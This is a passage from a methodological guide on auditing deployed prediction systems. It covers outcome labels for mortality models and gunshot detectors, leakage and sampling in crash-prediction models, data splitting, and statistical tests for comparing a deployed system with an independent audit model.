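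Clinicians' answers about whether a patient's death would surprise them are an unreliable substitute for recorded deaths. Lu and colleagues cite a review of 16 studies in which the question identified between 12% and 93% of the patients who went on to die. A doctor might not be surprised by the death of a patient whose risk is only 30%, but if the doctor labels ten such patients as positive, about three will die. Clinicians gave a positive label to 44% of patients on the general wards, while 24% died within the year in an earlier group of 5,965 patients used to test Stanford's model. In the audit, clinicians agreed with 80% of the model's flags, but only 61% of the patients it flagged in the earlier group died. The patients were different, so the label may not explain the whole gap, but an auditor should not read the 80% as the share of flagged patients who will die.

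The choice of outcome affects calibration most. In primary care, clinicians labelled 68 patients as positive where the Epic index had predicted about 16 deaths, and Lu and colleagues reported that the index underpredicted by a factor of 4.1 relative to clinicians. But they had asked these clinicians about the next two years, while the index predicts deaths within one year. Some of the shortfall is due to this mismatch, and some is probably due to the question itself.

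The label also biased the results towards Stanford's model. Clinicians could not see the Epic index, but Stanford's model was already in use, and its flag was visible in the patient's record. One of the cancer specialists sometimes consulted it before answering about patients with rarer cancers. Lu and colleagues acknowledge this bias. Stanford's model found 69% of the positive cases on the general wards, against 20% for the Epic index. But much of that difference arose because Stanford's model raised a flag at a risk of 25% and the Epic index at 45%.

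With the health spending example in mind, Lu and colleagues checked whether the share of positive labels differed between ethnic groups. They found no significant differences in primary care or on the cancer ward. On the general wards, the share was 18% for Hispanic patients whose race was recorded as "Other" and 68% for non-Hispanic Asian patients. This check can't show whether a label is fair, because the groups may really differ in risk. It also couldn't fully explain the audit's most worrying result. On the cancer ward, the Epic index flagged none of the 13 Hispanic men in the "Other" category whom clinicians had labelled as positive. Either the index underestimated these men's risk or the clinicians overestimated it. Lu and colleagues lean towards the first explanation but say they can't be certain without an objective label.

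The Epic scores for the cancer ward dated from June 2021, so by June 2022 the auditors could have counted deaths within a year of scoring, three months before their paper appeared. The audit itself took an average of 115 hours of work in each of the three settings, spread over eight to ten months. An auditor who needs a quick answer can use clinicians' judgements first and check them against deaths later.

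### What counts as a confirmed gunshot

Auditors of gunshot detectors have no outcome as clear as death to use as ground truth. ShotSpotter, which many American police forces use, detects gunfire with microphones placed around a city. Software flags a bang, an employee reviews the recording, and the company alerts police if the employee judges it to be a shot. Often nobody can establish afterwards whether a gun was fired. Auditors have to rely on what officers found at the scene, and they have used very different standards for counting an alert as correct.

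The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) covers 50,176 alerts over 17 months. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight of Its Agreement with ShotSpotter* (2024) covers eight sampled months in 2022 and 2023. More recent figures come from the Pittsburgh City Controller's *Department of Public Safety ShotSpotter System* (2025) and Ramjee and Wong's *Detroit Is Spending Millions on Gunshot Detection Tech* (2026), which covers 5,853 alerts.

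| City | What counts as success | Share of alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Detroit | An arrest | 0.03% |
| Chicago | An outcome code for a likely gun crime | 9.1% |
| New York, June 2023 | A gun, ballistic evidence, video, a witness, a victim, an arrest or an emergency call | 13% |
| Detroit | A recovered gun | 13.6% |
| Pittsburgh | A written report | 16% |
| Pittsburgh | An arrest, a warning, a report, or a note that no report was needed | 63% |

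None of these figures is the share of alerts that were gunfire. In Chicago, 8,346 alerts had no recorded outcome, and leaving them out raises the rate from 9.1% to 10.9%. Deborah Witzburg, then the deputy inspector general for public safety, stated in *OIG Finds That ShotSpotter Alerts Rarely Lead to Evidence of a Gun-Related Crime* (2021) that the study was about operational value, not technological accuracy. The label is reasonable for that purpose, because a city can find out how often alerts lead to evidence by counting the ones that did, provided officers keep proper records.

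Such a label can establish little about accuracy, as New York's figures show. Of 940 alerts in June 2023, police confirmed 122 as shootings and found 47 to be unfounded, for example because of firecrackers. The other 771 were unconfirmed, meaning officers found no evidence either way. The share of alerts that were correct could therefore be anywhere from 13%, if none of the unconfirmed alerts was a shot, to 95%, if all of them were. If no confirmations were false, the formula gives 13% = *s* × *p*, where *p* is now the share of alerts that were gunfire and *s* is the chance that officers find evidence of a real shot. If they find it half the time, about a quarter of the alerts were real, and if they find it one time in five, about two-thirds were. The audit contains no estimate of *s*. Some confirmations may also be false, since an emergency call counts as evidence and the caller may have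 heard the same firework as the microphones.

The police department objected that the label covers only what officers find on first arrival, and that later evidence can confirm a shooting. The New York City Comptroller replied that the department doesn't keep the data needed to test this. The objection is sound when the label is used to measure accuracy, but it doesn't affect the comptroller's estimate that officers spent 427 hours that month on alerts they could not confirm.

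The department's own measure had a worse fault. Its contract with the company required a score of at least 90% on this formula:

$$\frac{\text{alerts}}{\text{alerts} + \text{missed shootings} + \text{shootings dismissed as other noise}}$$

Every alert counts as a success here, even if there was no shot, but a shooting counts as missed only if police confirmed it. In Manhattan in February 2022 there were 105 alerts and 30 missed or dismissed shootings, for a score of 78%. If the company had sent another 105 alerts that month, all of them false, the score would have risen to 88%. A stricter calculation would also require police confirmation before counting an alert as a success. If police had confirmed 13% of the original 105 alerts, the citywide rate in June 2023, the system would have detected about 14 of 44 confirmed shootings, or 31%. That figure is also biased, because a shooting the system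 missed becomes known only when an emergency caller or a patrol reports it.

In Pittsburgh, a looser definition of success roughly quadrupled the success rate of alerts but hardly changed how they compared with emergency calls about gunfire. The City Controller found that officers wrote a report after 16% of alerts and 14% of calls. When the auditors also counted cases in which officers had noted that no report was needed, the rates were 63% and 61%. One could still object that these figures make alerts look better than they are, because officers respond to alerts faster and with a more exact location, and so may be more likely to find evidence of a real shot.

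Evaluators in Fayetteville, North Carolina, could not make this comparison. The Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Wilson Center Releases Independent Evaluation of Fayetteville's ShotSpotter Installation*, which covers the 18 months to March 2025, notes that the data contained no comparable outcomes for incidents reported only by an emergency call, and no record of whether officers had verified the gunshots. The evaluators found that officers collected evidence most often when an incident produced both an alert and a call. They suggested giving lower priority to alerts for a single shot that no caller had reported.

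Two of the cities have since reconsidered ShotSpotter. New York Comptroller Brad Lander refused to register a renewal of the city's contract, saying mainly that it broke procurement rules (*Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal*). Chicago stopped using ShotSpotter more than two years ago and is now revising a plan to test gunshot detection again, according to CBS News' *City making changes to Chicago's gunshot detection pilot program* (2026).

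### Checking the verdict with a second label

An auditor can begin by listing the harm and every record in which it might appear. Of the possible labels that supply enough events and aren't influenced by the system's warnings, the main one should usually be the closest to the harm. The auditor should also specify in the plan how to treat unclear cases, such as New York's 771 unconfirmed alerts. The success rate is 13% if those alerts are counted as false, 95% if they are counted as real and 72% if they are left out.

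The next step is to choose a second label whose errors have a different cause from the main label's. It doesn't need to be better than the main one. The hand-marked slowdowns on Interstate 24 are a poor check on radar speeds because they come from the same radar. Insurance claims would be a good check on a traffic centre's log, since a driver with a damaged car has the same reason to claim whether or not a sign lit up beforehand.

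Suppose that, on the invented road with the useless system, insurers received claims for half of the crashes in each group, which is 20 after a warning and 180 without one. Crashes with a claim then occur in 1% of the hours in both groups, so the apparent doubling of risk disappears. The auditor can also use the claims to measure what share of crashes the log records. The log contains 18 of the 20 crashes with a claim that followed a warning and 81 of the 180 that didn't, so its recording rates are 90% and 45%. Dividing the log's 36 and 162 crashes by these rates gives the true totals of 40 and 360.

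If 18 of 20 crashes with claims appear in the log, the true recording rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. Serious crashes are also more likely to produce a claim and to be logged, so checking the log against claims will tend to overstate its completeness. This bias matters less for comparing cases with and without a warning if it is similar in both.

The second label needn't cover the whole system. On Interstate 24, 15 mornings of camera data from four miles of road were enough to test two conclusions that an auditor might have drawn from the radar: that the AI warns drivers better than the older rules did, and that it misses almost nothing. On the hand-marked slowdowns, the AI responded in under a minute on average, against just over two minutes for the rules. The camera data also support the first conclusion, with 88.6% of needed warnings given by the AI against 74.4%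 by the rules, but they contradict the second. When the labels disagree like this and the auditor can trace the disagreement to a known fault in one of them, the auditor should use the other. If the cause is unknown, the auditor should publish both results and not claim either as the system's accuracy.

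## Building the audit model from sensor data

Once the auditor has chosen a label, most of the work on the audit model goes into preparing the data. Mistakes at this stage usually make the model seem more accurate than it is. The auditor then counts unforeseeable crashes as foreseeable, which makes the deployed system look worse than it should.

### Checking the sensors

The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Validate Field Devices and Data Streams Before Initiating Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support* (2026) presents a lesson from the Interstate 24 project: roadside devices and data feeds should ideally be fully working and producing reliable, consistent data before anyone starts developing an AI model or collecting baseline data for an evaluation. An auditor can't repair a sensor after the fact, but can find out which sensors worked properly and when.

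Tennessee's network of more than 800 radar detectors had many of the faults to look for in sensor data, including outages, noise, wrong settings and calibration drift (Barbour, Baroud and colleagues, 2024, *TDOT RDS Data Quality Assurance and High-Resolution Content Enhancement*). The researchers classed detectors as problematic if they were out of service more than 5% of the time. The state checked once a month that each device was running, but the researchers judged this insufficient.

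Wrong settings are harder to find than outages because the data keep arriving. For example, each radar unit numbers its detection zones outwards from itself, while Tennessee numbers its lanes from the left. If a technician matches the two wrongly, the fast lane's speeds appear under the slow lane. An auditor can catch this from the data alone. At one detector that Barbour and colleagues inspected, speeds varied by about 20 mph from the leftmost lane to the rightmost, as they expected. If a detector shows higher speeds in the right lanes than in the left, its lanes may be mislabeled.

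The auditor also needs the date of every recalibration. If a detector read 5 mph too low until March, a model trained on the earlier readings will treat ordinary traffic in April as unusually fast. This could easily happen on Interstate 24. Barbour and colleagues worked on Tennessee's detectors from late 2022 to early 2025, and the speed limit signs went live midway through that period. Some readings from before the signs may therefore come from miscalibrated detectors.

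Where a denser set of sensors exists, it can serve as a check. Ji, Gloudemans and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Adaptive Smoothing Methods for Freeway Traffic Reconstruction*, tuned a method for filling the gaps between detectors by matching four hours of Interstate 24's radar readings to speeds from the roadside cameras. An auditor shouldn't use that method to fill gaps in the model's inputs, because it estimates the speed at each moment partly from later readings. Traffic centres normally carry forward the most recent reading, which avoids this problem.

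The audit model is worth training twice, once on the data as the deployed system received them and once on corrected data. Auditors can use only the first version to judge what the deployed system could have predicted. If the second version predicts crashes that the first one misses, the operator should probably fix the sensors before blaming the AI.

### Lining up the clocks

The radar, the controller and the crash log may use different clocks. For part of the year, a log that switches to daylight-saving time is an hour ahead of one that stays on standard time. The auditor can compare the radar and controller clocks by checking that the signs change shortly after the slowdowns that triggered them.

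Crash times cause more trouble. In a hypothetical example, a system decides at 8:00 whether to warn of a crash in the next hour. A crash happens at 7:58 but isn't logged until 8:07. An auditor who uses the log time will count it as a crash between 8:00 and 9:00, and the radar readings up to 8:00 will include two minutes of traffic braking behind it. The audit model will then learn to treat sudden braking as a predictor of crashes, even though the crash caused the braking.

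This is leakage, the use of information that did not exist when the decision was made. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) defines leakage relative to the time of the prediction and its intended use, so the same reading can be legitimate for one decision and leakage for another. Here the readings existed at 8:00, but the crash had already happened, so the model is detecting the crash instead of predicting it.

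The same mistake can inflate the deployed system's results. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation, the signs on Interstate 24 responded on average nine minutes before the traffic centre received a report of a crash. An auditor who treated the time of the report as the time of the crash would count this fast detection as prediction.

Subtracting nine minutes from every report doesn't solve the problem, because the delays vary unpredictably. Coursey, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *FT-AED*, trained crash detectors on a month of Interstate 24 radar data. To keep only normal traffic in the training set, they assumed that a report could come up to 30 minutes late and that the effects of a crash could last two hours. Even official crash times can be wrong. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Lane-Level Crash Detection on Freeways Using Sparse Telematics Data*, used location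 data from vehicles in Wisconsin and detected 13% of crashes more than three minutes before the officially reported time. The most likely explanation is that the official times were late.

Each input window should therefore end before the decision and some way before the earliest plausible time of the crash. Hossain, Huda and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Classical Two-phase and Kerner Three-phase Traffic Flow Theories*, studied readings from one to nine minutes before 620 crashes on Tokyo expressways. If Tokyo's crash times were recorded as late as some of Wisconsin's, the last few minutes of readings would sometimes come from after the crash. An auditor can test for this by moving every crash time earlier, by 10 minutes and then by 30, and refitting the model. A model that predicts crashes should lose a little accuracy, whereas one that detects crashes that have already happened will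 lose most of it.

Averaged sensor data can also include readings from after the event being predicted. *A new spatiotemporal convolutional neural network model for short-term crash prediction* assigns each crash on the M1 to the half hour in which it happened and trains its classifier on traffic averages for that same half hour, which can include the jam after the crash. This doesn't inflate the test results, because the test inputs were forecasts made from earlier data. But it may affect the paper's ranking of variation in speed as the most important factor in crashes, since a crash also causes variation in speed.

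### Leaving out the system's own traces

The audit model's inputs should not include the deployed system's recommendations. If the posted speed limit were an input, the model could learn that low limits tend to precede crashes and repeat the system's judgement. Agreement between the two would then be little evidence that the judgement was right.

The auditor also needs to remove indirect traces of the system's output. In a hospital, a nurse may order a blood test because of an alarm, so the existence of the test can reveal what the system recommended. On a road, drivers slow down in response to the system's signs, and the radar records the lower speeds. The auditor can't drop speed from a crash model, but can train it on data from before the signs went live. The Tennessee Department of Transportation's *ATCMTD Final Report for the TDOT Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support System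 (DSS)* (2025) gives that date as 20 June 2023 and uses earlier records, starting in January 2021, as its baseline. When the model scores later cases, the traffic data will still reflect the signs' effects, which is a separate problem.

### Leakage in predicting secondary crashes

A secondary crash happens in the disruption behind an earlier one. In *Real-time Secondary Crash Likelihood Prediction Excluding Post Primary Crash Features*, Han, Abdel-Aty and colleagues (2026) point out that existing models rely on facts such as the severity and duration of the first crash. Police and transport agencies usually take several days to verify these, so the models can't work in real time. A test on past records wouldn't reveal this problem, because those records already include the verified facts.

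Han and colleagues collected data on 21,236 crashes from 2019 to 2022 on three freeways in central Florida, of which 513 were secondary. They used only traffic, weather and road layout as inputs. Some of the traffic readings came from after the first crash, but stopped five minutes before the second. This isn't leakage, because the decision is whether to warn of a second crash. They built three models and issued a warning if any of the three did.

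| Model | What it tells apart | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| First crash | Crashes that led to another, and crashes that didn't | 0.654 |
| Second crash, version 1 | Traffic before a second crash, and traffic after an ordinary crash | 0.744 |
| Second crash, version 2 | Traffic before a second crash, and crash-free traffic | 0.902 |
| Combined | | 0.952 |

The combined model caught 91% of secondary crashes at a false-alarm rate of 20%. However, the highest AUC among the three separate models comes from the easiest comparison. Han and colleagues counted a crash as secondary only if it happened within two hours and two miles of an earlier one, in traffic that was slower than normal for that place and time. The crash-free cases could come from traffic at any speed. The label therefore still overlaps with the inputs, although Han and colleagues removed one source of leakage, and Version 2 could score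 well just by detecting a jam. Since the system runs only after a crash, when jams are common, 0.744 is probably a better guide to what it adds.

The system then ran live at a Florida traffic centre from 1 November to 18 December 2023. It caught 19 of 24 secondary crashes (79%) at a false-alarm rate of 34%. Both rates were worse than before, so a different warning threshold can't explain the change. With only 24 crashes, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 91%, so the drop in detection may be due to chance. The rise in false alarms is less likely to be due to chance, because uneventful cases are much more common.

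### Sampling rare events

Crash data consist almost entirely of cases without a crash. The M1 model's data for 2019 contain 244 crashes, and over 99.99% of the half-hour cases have none. Most of the cases without a crash add little information and slow the fitting, so researchers often keep every crash and only a sample of the others. Han and colleagues aimed for four comparison cases per secondary crash.

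A model trained on such a sample gives probabilities that are far too high, but the auditor can correct them. The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*). If the auditor keeps all the events and a random fraction *q* of the non-events, then

$$\text{true odds} = \text{sampled odds} \times q$$

This holds because, among cases with any given set of readings, sampling keeps every event but only a fraction *q* of the non-events. If *q* = 0.01, a probability of 50% in the sampled data corresponds to odds of 1, so the true odds are 0.01 and the true probability is about 1%. A sampled probability of 90% corresponds to a true probability of about 8%. If an auditor kept four non-events per crash from the M1 data, *q* would be below 0.0004, and a sampled probability of 50% would correspond to a true risk of less than one in 2,500.

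The correction leaves the order of the cases unchanged, so it doesn't affect the AUC. A paper can therefore report a good AUC from a model whose probabilities are over a thousand times too high.

The formula fails if the non-events aren't a random sample. Han and colleagues matched their comparison cases to the crashes by place and hour. Matching helps isolate the effect of traffic, but it hides differences in risk between places and hours. An auditor who needs probabilities should sample at random or work out a separate *q* for each place and hour. In *Freeway real-time crash prediction using floating car data*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on matched cases from two Shanghai freeways but validated it on all the data, which at least tests it on the real mix of cases.

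Some researchers add artificial crashes instead, usually by blending the readings from real ones. The M1 model's training data included artificial crashes, but its test data contained only original records. Adding the artificial crashes before splitting the data would have put near-copies of the test crashes into the training set. The formula is also only approximate for blended cases, so the auditor would have to recalibrate the model on real cases.

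If there are too few crashes even after keeping them all, near misses may help. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Simulating the Unseen* that crash models should learn from near misses, and note that one large American driving study recorded hundreds of crashes but thousands of near misses. They acknowledge that nobody agrees on how close a near miss must be to signal danger. An auditor could train the model on near misses but should still test it on crashes.

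### Splitting the data by time and place

Holding back a random share of the cases, the usual way to test a model, overstates accuracy when the data come from sensors. Two radar readings taken 30 seconds or 0.3 miles apart often come from the same queue, and a random split will put one in the training set and the other in the test set. The model can then score well by memorizing the traffic on particular mornings.

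*RainCheck* (2026), a study of rainfall forecasts in Bangladesh, tested a model whose only inputs were the weather station and the date. Under a random split it reached an AUC of 0.889, higher than any model reached on later years, even those given the previous week's rainfall. The date alone can't be that informative, but rain often falls at several stations on the same day, so the model could learn from other stations' records that a particular day had been wet. When predicting the amount of rain, it explained 19% of the variation under the random split, 8% in later years and none at stations excluded from its training data.

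*Which Leakage Types Matter* (2026), which covers 2,047 datasets, reports that random splits are adequate when the cases are unrelated. For related cases, the paper describes a fair way to measure the error from random splitting, which is to compare the results of testing forwards in time with those of a random split that uses equally small training sets. The sizes should match because a model tested forwards in time often has less data to learn from, which by itself lowers its accuracy.

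A bad split can also lead the auditor to choose the wrong model. Essus, Vatsavai and Rachunok (2026), in *Data Leakage Inflates Generalizability of Power Outage Prediction Models*, predicted how many customers in each county on the US East Coast would lose power on 28 days with widespread outages. They compared ordinary weather variables with 2,560 features from a large AI weather model. The table gives the average error, in customers.

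| Inputs | Random 20% held out | One state held out | One day held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather variables | 1,807 | 2,186 | 2,766 |
| AI weather features | 1,720 | 2,530 | 3,347 |

The AI features look better under the random split but are clearly worse for a new state or a new day. Essus and colleagues also found that the models often failed to beat a baseline that predicts the same average for every county. This baseline is harder to beat than it sounds, because it used the average of the test cases, which no forecaster would know in advance.

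For an audit of one road, the auditor should hold out whole days of data from every detector, all later than the training period. *bioLeak* (2026) notes that some data also need a gap between the training and held-out periods. On a road, the gap should be at least as long as the input window plus the label's time horizon. The auditor needs to hold out whole stretches of road only if the model will be used on roads it hasn't seen. The audit model may learn from the road's own history, since the deployed system's developers could have studied it too.

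The training data should also end before the audited decisions were made. Suppose a new junction opens in May and causes crashes all summer. A model trained on the whole year would rate the junction as dangerous on its first day, and the auditor would wrongly fault the system for missing a risk that no crash data had yet shown. The auditor can refit the model each month on all the data up to that point, but the newer data will include traffic that the system has influenced.

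### A readable model and a flexible one

A readable model, such as a logistic regression, adds up a few weighted inputs like speed, variation in speed, rain and time of day. A flexible one, such as a neural network or a large set of decision trees, can also learn how inputs interact, for example that rain matters only when traffic is fast. The auditor should fit one of each and compare them on the same held-out days.

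The readable model makes some mistakes easy to spot. *Model validation in machine learning* lists implausibly high accuracy from one or a few inputs as a warning sign of leakage, and the auditor can identify those inputs in a short list of weights. Flexible models are also better at memorizing. *Protocol before progress* (2026) tests predictions of ships' paths. When no ship appeared in both the training data and the data used to check the model, one neural network's error stopped falling after 13 passes through the data. Under a random split, its error kept falling until the 28th pass, presumably because the network was learning the habits of particular ships.

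Published comparisons often favour the more complex model, but not always for good reasons. The M1 developers report that simpler neural networks missed most crashes, but they appear to have counted a prediction as a crash only when its probability exceeded 50%. A well-calibrated model would almost never give such a high probability to an event that occurs in fewer than one case in 10,000, so the comparison doesn't show which network ranks cases best. In Florida, the method mattered less than the choice of comparison cases. The six methods that Han and colleagues tried for version 1 had AUCs from 0.684 to 0.731, whereas switching to crash-free comparison cases raised the AUC of the combined methods from 0.744 to 0.902.

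If the flexible model is only slightly better than the readable one on later days, the readable one is the better choice, because the operator can check it and dispute its predictions. If the flexible model is much better, the auditor should first check for leakage. If there is none, the auditor should use the flexible model as the benchmark, because the readable one would understate how much was foreseeable.

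### How accurate recent crash models are

The table compares the results and gives the label and base rate for each. The Wisconsin system detects crashes after they happen, and the others are designed to predict them.

| Model | Event | Share of test cases with the event | Events caught | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1, southbound | Crash in the next half hour | Under 0.01% | 75.3% | 18.4% |
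| M1, northbound | Crash in the next half hour | Under 0.01% | 78.1% | 19.8% |
| Florida, past data | Secondary crash | 22–27%, due to sampling | 91% | 20% |
| Florida, live | Secondary crash | Not reported | 79% | 34% |
| Wisconsin | Crash already under way | About 14% | 75% | 0.6% |

The Wisconsin base rate can be calculated from the overall accuracy of 96% and the two rates in the table, though Liang and colleagues don't state it in their summary of results. Crashes are far rarer in real traffic, so a much larger share of alerts would be false in use. The Wisconsin result is still a useful warning to auditors, because detection produced about a thirtieth as many false alarms as prediction on the M1 while catching a similar share of crashes. If an audit model is said to predict crashes with a false-alarm rate under 1%, it is probably detecting crashes that have already happened.

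The M1 figures are the most relevant to an audit, because they come from later months and the real mix of cases. A half hour that the model flagged was about four times as likely as average to contain a crash. But at a base rate of 0.01%, only about one flagged half hour in 2,400 would contain one. The invented audit model described earlier, which caught 88% of crashes with a false-alarm rate of 5%, found 16 missed crashes in 200 hours, but on a road where crashes were a hundred times as common. To find as many, an auditor with a model like the M1's would need almost 40,000 flagged half hours in which the system gave no warning, even if the absence of a warning did not make a crash any less likely.

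### The entry test

Before using the model to judge anything, the auditor should test it on held-out days from before the audit period.

The audit model should first rank cases better than a crude model that uses only the hour, the weekday and the stretch of road. It doesn't need to reach a particular AUC, because Mullainathan and Obermeyer's approach works even with a weak model.

After any correction for sampling, the model's probabilities also have to be accurate, especially for the riskiest cases. The auditor can check this more strictly when there are more crashes. If the model predicts 88 crashes among its high-risk hours, the actual number could range from about 70 to 106 by chance alone. If it predicts 10, the range is about 4 to 16, and a model that overstates the risk by 50% could easily pass the check. An auditor with so few crashes should report the observed crash rates and avoid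 conclusions that depend on the model's exact probabilities.

Finally, the model's predictions should stay similar when the auditor refits it, perhaps 20 times, each time on a new random set of training days. Suppose that on the invented road, 150 of the 200 hours in which only the audit model predicted danger stay in the high-risk group in nearly every refit. If those 150 hours contain 14 of the 16 missed crashes, the finding doesn't depend on one particular fit. It would depend mostly on the original fit if only 60 hours stayed in the group and they contained three of the crashes.

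Accuracy figures don't show this kind of instability. The six methods in the Florida study had similar AUCs for version 1, but the correlations between their predictions ranged from 0.63 to 0.88. Han and colleagues take these correlations as a sign that the models are consistent, and that much agreement may be enough for a system that averages or combines the six. In an audit, however, a correlation of 0.63 means that two equally accurate models could identify quite different hours as ones the deployed system missed. The auditor should therefore criticize particular decisions only for hours that nearly all refits rate as dangerous, and should register the finished model before looking at the outcomes.

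## Testing the system and the audit model against what happened

After registering the finished audit model, the auditor can open the outcome data. The calculations below use an invented road, different from the one described earlier. The data cover 10,000 road-segment hours and 100 incidents. The deployed system issued 1,000 warnings, so the auditor treats the 1,000 hours that the audit model rates riskiest as that model's warnings.

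| Who warned | Hours | Incidents | Share with an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 600 | 36 | 6.0% |
| Only the system | 400 | 6 | 1.5% |
| Only the audit model | 400 | 16 | 4.0% |
| Neither | 8,600 | 42 | 0.49% |

The system clearly tracks risk. Incidents occurred in 42 of the 1,000 hours with a warning (4.2%) and in 58 of the other 9,000 (0.64%). If the 1,000 warnings had been issued at random, they would have caught about ten incidents. The rate with a warning was 6.5 times the rate without one, though with 100 incidents the true ratio could plausibly be between 4.4 and 9.6. The auditor should report this result before comparing the system with the audit model, because the system can do worse than the model and still be useful.

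The audit model caught 52 incidents to the system's 42. Both sides caught 36 of these and both missed another 42, and those 78 incidents don't help to decide which side is better. The evidence lies in the other 22, of which the audit model caught 16 and the system six. If the two were equally good, each of the 22 would be like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 16 to 6, in either direction, is

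$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{6}\binom{22}{k}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{22} = 2\times\frac{110{,}056}{4{,}194{,}304} \approx 0.052$$

This is the exact McNemar test. A *p* of about 0.05 is moderate evidence that the audit model is better, and 0.052 is practically the same evidence as 0.048. The plausible range for the audit model's long-run share of the incidents that only one side catches is more informative. It runs from 50% to 89%, so the audit model may be no better than the system or far better.

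Both sides faced the same 100 incidents. A common mistake is to compare 52% with 42% as if they came from two separate groups of 100, which gives a *p* of 0.16.

### Giving both sides the same number of warnings

If the audit model issued 2,000 warnings and the system issued 1,000, the audit model would catch more incidents simply by warning more often. Giving both the same number of warnings removes this advantage. It also means that one comparison is enough, because whichever catches ten more incidents must also raise ten fewer false alarms.

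The share of crashes a system catches can mislead if the system raises alarms often, as a test in Florida shows. *Application of Dynamic Crash Prediction Methodologies* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2020) evaluated WayCare's commercial crash predictor on Interstate 95. The predictor uses nine hours of traffic and crash data to decide whether to raise an alarm for the next three hours. It was run on past data, so its alarms couldn't affect drivers. Over three months of 2020, it caught 60% of the crashes between 3 and 6 p.m. Wang and colleagues called this good performance and recommended using the predictor on freeways first. But it had raised alarms in 160 of the 361 afternoon windows, and the same number of random alarms would have caught about 44% of the crashes.

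The result looks different again when split by period.

| Afternoons on Interstate 95 | Windows with an alarm | Crashes caught | Crash rate with an alarm | Crash rate without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January and February 2020 | 94 of 153 (61%) | 16 of 25 (64%) | 17% | 15% |
| July 2020 | 66 of 208 (32%) | 12 of 22 (55%) | 18% | 7% |

Wang and colleagues noticed that the share of crashes caught was lower in July and suggested that the pandemic had hurt the model. The counts point the other way. In winter the alarms did hardly better than chance, and in July they caught more than half of the crashes with alarms in a third of the windows. (There are so few crashes that the difference between the two periods may itself be due to chance.)

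Time of day explains roughly half of the predictor's remaining advantage over random alarms. Across all the times of day tested, the predictor raised 162 alarms and caught 28 crashes, compared with about 15 for random alarms. All but two of its alarms fell in the afternoon, when crashes were more common, and placing 162 alarms at random among the afternoon windows would have caught about 21. The predictor also produced no output for more than half of the windows, and nobody knows whether those windows were typical.

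The Missouri Department of Transportation's *I-270 Predictive Layered Operations Initiative* (2024) reports how often a crash followed when a commercial system marked a stretch of road as risky. This rate rose from 1.4% in February 2022 to 10.9% in October 2023, but by then the supplier had cut the number of marked stretches and shortened each prediction from three hours to one. According to the department's project page, the system could mark anywhere from one location to about 70 in a three-hour period. A system that marks only its riskiest few locations will be right more often even if its ranking hasn't improved. The shorter window tends to lower the rate, because it leaves less time for a crash. To tell how much the system had improved, an auditor would need the crash rate on unmarked stretches and a comparison of the two periods with the same number of stretches marked.

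If staff can handle only a limited number of warnings per shift, it makes more sense to match the numbers within each shift than over the whole period.

The system and the audit model also need the same rule for what counts as a warning. The Hypotension Prediction Index is a commercial score that predicts low blood pressure during surgery from the pressure wave in an artery. *The hypotension prediction index versus mean arterial pressure in predicting intraoperative hypotension* (Rellum, Noteboom and colleagues, 2025) compared it with simple alarms that go off when average blood pressure falls below a fixed level. The study used recordings from 91 patients whose doctors had not seen the index. Low blood pressure followed 56% of the index's pop-up alerts and 20% to 32% of the simple alarms, depending on the level.

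However, the pop-up appears only after the index has stayed high for 40 seconds, whereas the simple alarms went off immediately. The index's instant alert was right 31% of the time, about the same as the better simple alarms. When Rellum and colleagues applied the 40-second rule to the simple alarms as well, the differences mostly disappeared, so most of the index's apparent advantage came from a waiting rule that any monitor could use.

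### When the AUC misleads

Using the AUC to compare a full range of probabilities with yes-or-no warnings is unfair to the system, even though it seems to avoid the problem of matching. On the invented road, the system's warnings have an AUC of 0.66 and the audit model's 1,000 warnings have an AUC of 0.71. Suppose the audit model's full range of probabilities has an AUC of 0.83. Only 0.05 of the 0.17 gap between that and the system's AUC reflects better warnings. The other 0.12 comes from scoring the audit model on its full range of probabilities instead of its warnings.

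A controller that chooses among five speed limits has the same problem to a lesser degree. The auditor can sort the audit model's predictions into five levels, each with as many hours as the controller assigned to the corresponding speed limit, and then compare the AUCs.

Two fine-grained scores can also have nearly the same AUC but produce different numbers of alerts at the same sensitivity. Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024), in *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, compared six scores on 362,926 stays at seven hospitals in the Yale New Haven system. Each score is meant to warn that a patient will die or need intensive care within 24 hours. The commercial Rothman Index had an AUC of 0.828, and the National Early Warning Score, which nurses can work out without a computer, had 0.829. At thresholds where both had a sensitivity of about 51%, the Rothman Index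 raised an alert at 8.2% of readings and the simpler score at 6.0%. A hospital using the Rothman Index would therefore get over a third more alerts for about the same sensitivity.

Exact matching can be impossible when a score has few possible values. Edelson and colleagues wanted every score to have about the same sensitivity, but one simple score takes only whole numbers, and its nearest threshold gave a sensitivity of 44% instead of 51%. If a system's levels allow only 700 or 1,300 warnings, the auditor should run the comparison at both totals, setting the audit model to issue the same number of warnings as the system each time.

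### What each side knows that the other doesn't

Counting warnings discards most of the audit model's detail. A regression on held-out data can use all of it:

$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{outcome}) = a + b\cdot(\text{system output}) + c\cdot(\text{audit model's log-odds})$$

The logit, or log-odds, is the natural logarithm of the odds. The system output is 1 for a warning and 0 otherwise. If the system sets a speed limit, the output could be the reduction in tens of miles an hour. A score may need rescaling first. *Distill-and-Compare* (2017), which used outcomes to help audit four risk-scoring models, stresses that raw scores can have a distorted scale. If *b* and *c* were estimated on the audit model's own training data, *c* would be too high and *b* too low.

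| *b* | *c* | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | Near 1 | The audit model already contains whatever the system knows about the risk |
| Above 0 | Above 0 | Each has some information that the other lacks |
| Above 0 | Near 0 | The audit model adds nothing, so it gives no grounds for criticizing the system |
| Near 0 | Near 0 | Neither predicts the outcome, or there are too few incidents to tell |
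| Below 0 | Above 0 | At the same estimated risk, incidents are rarer after a warning |

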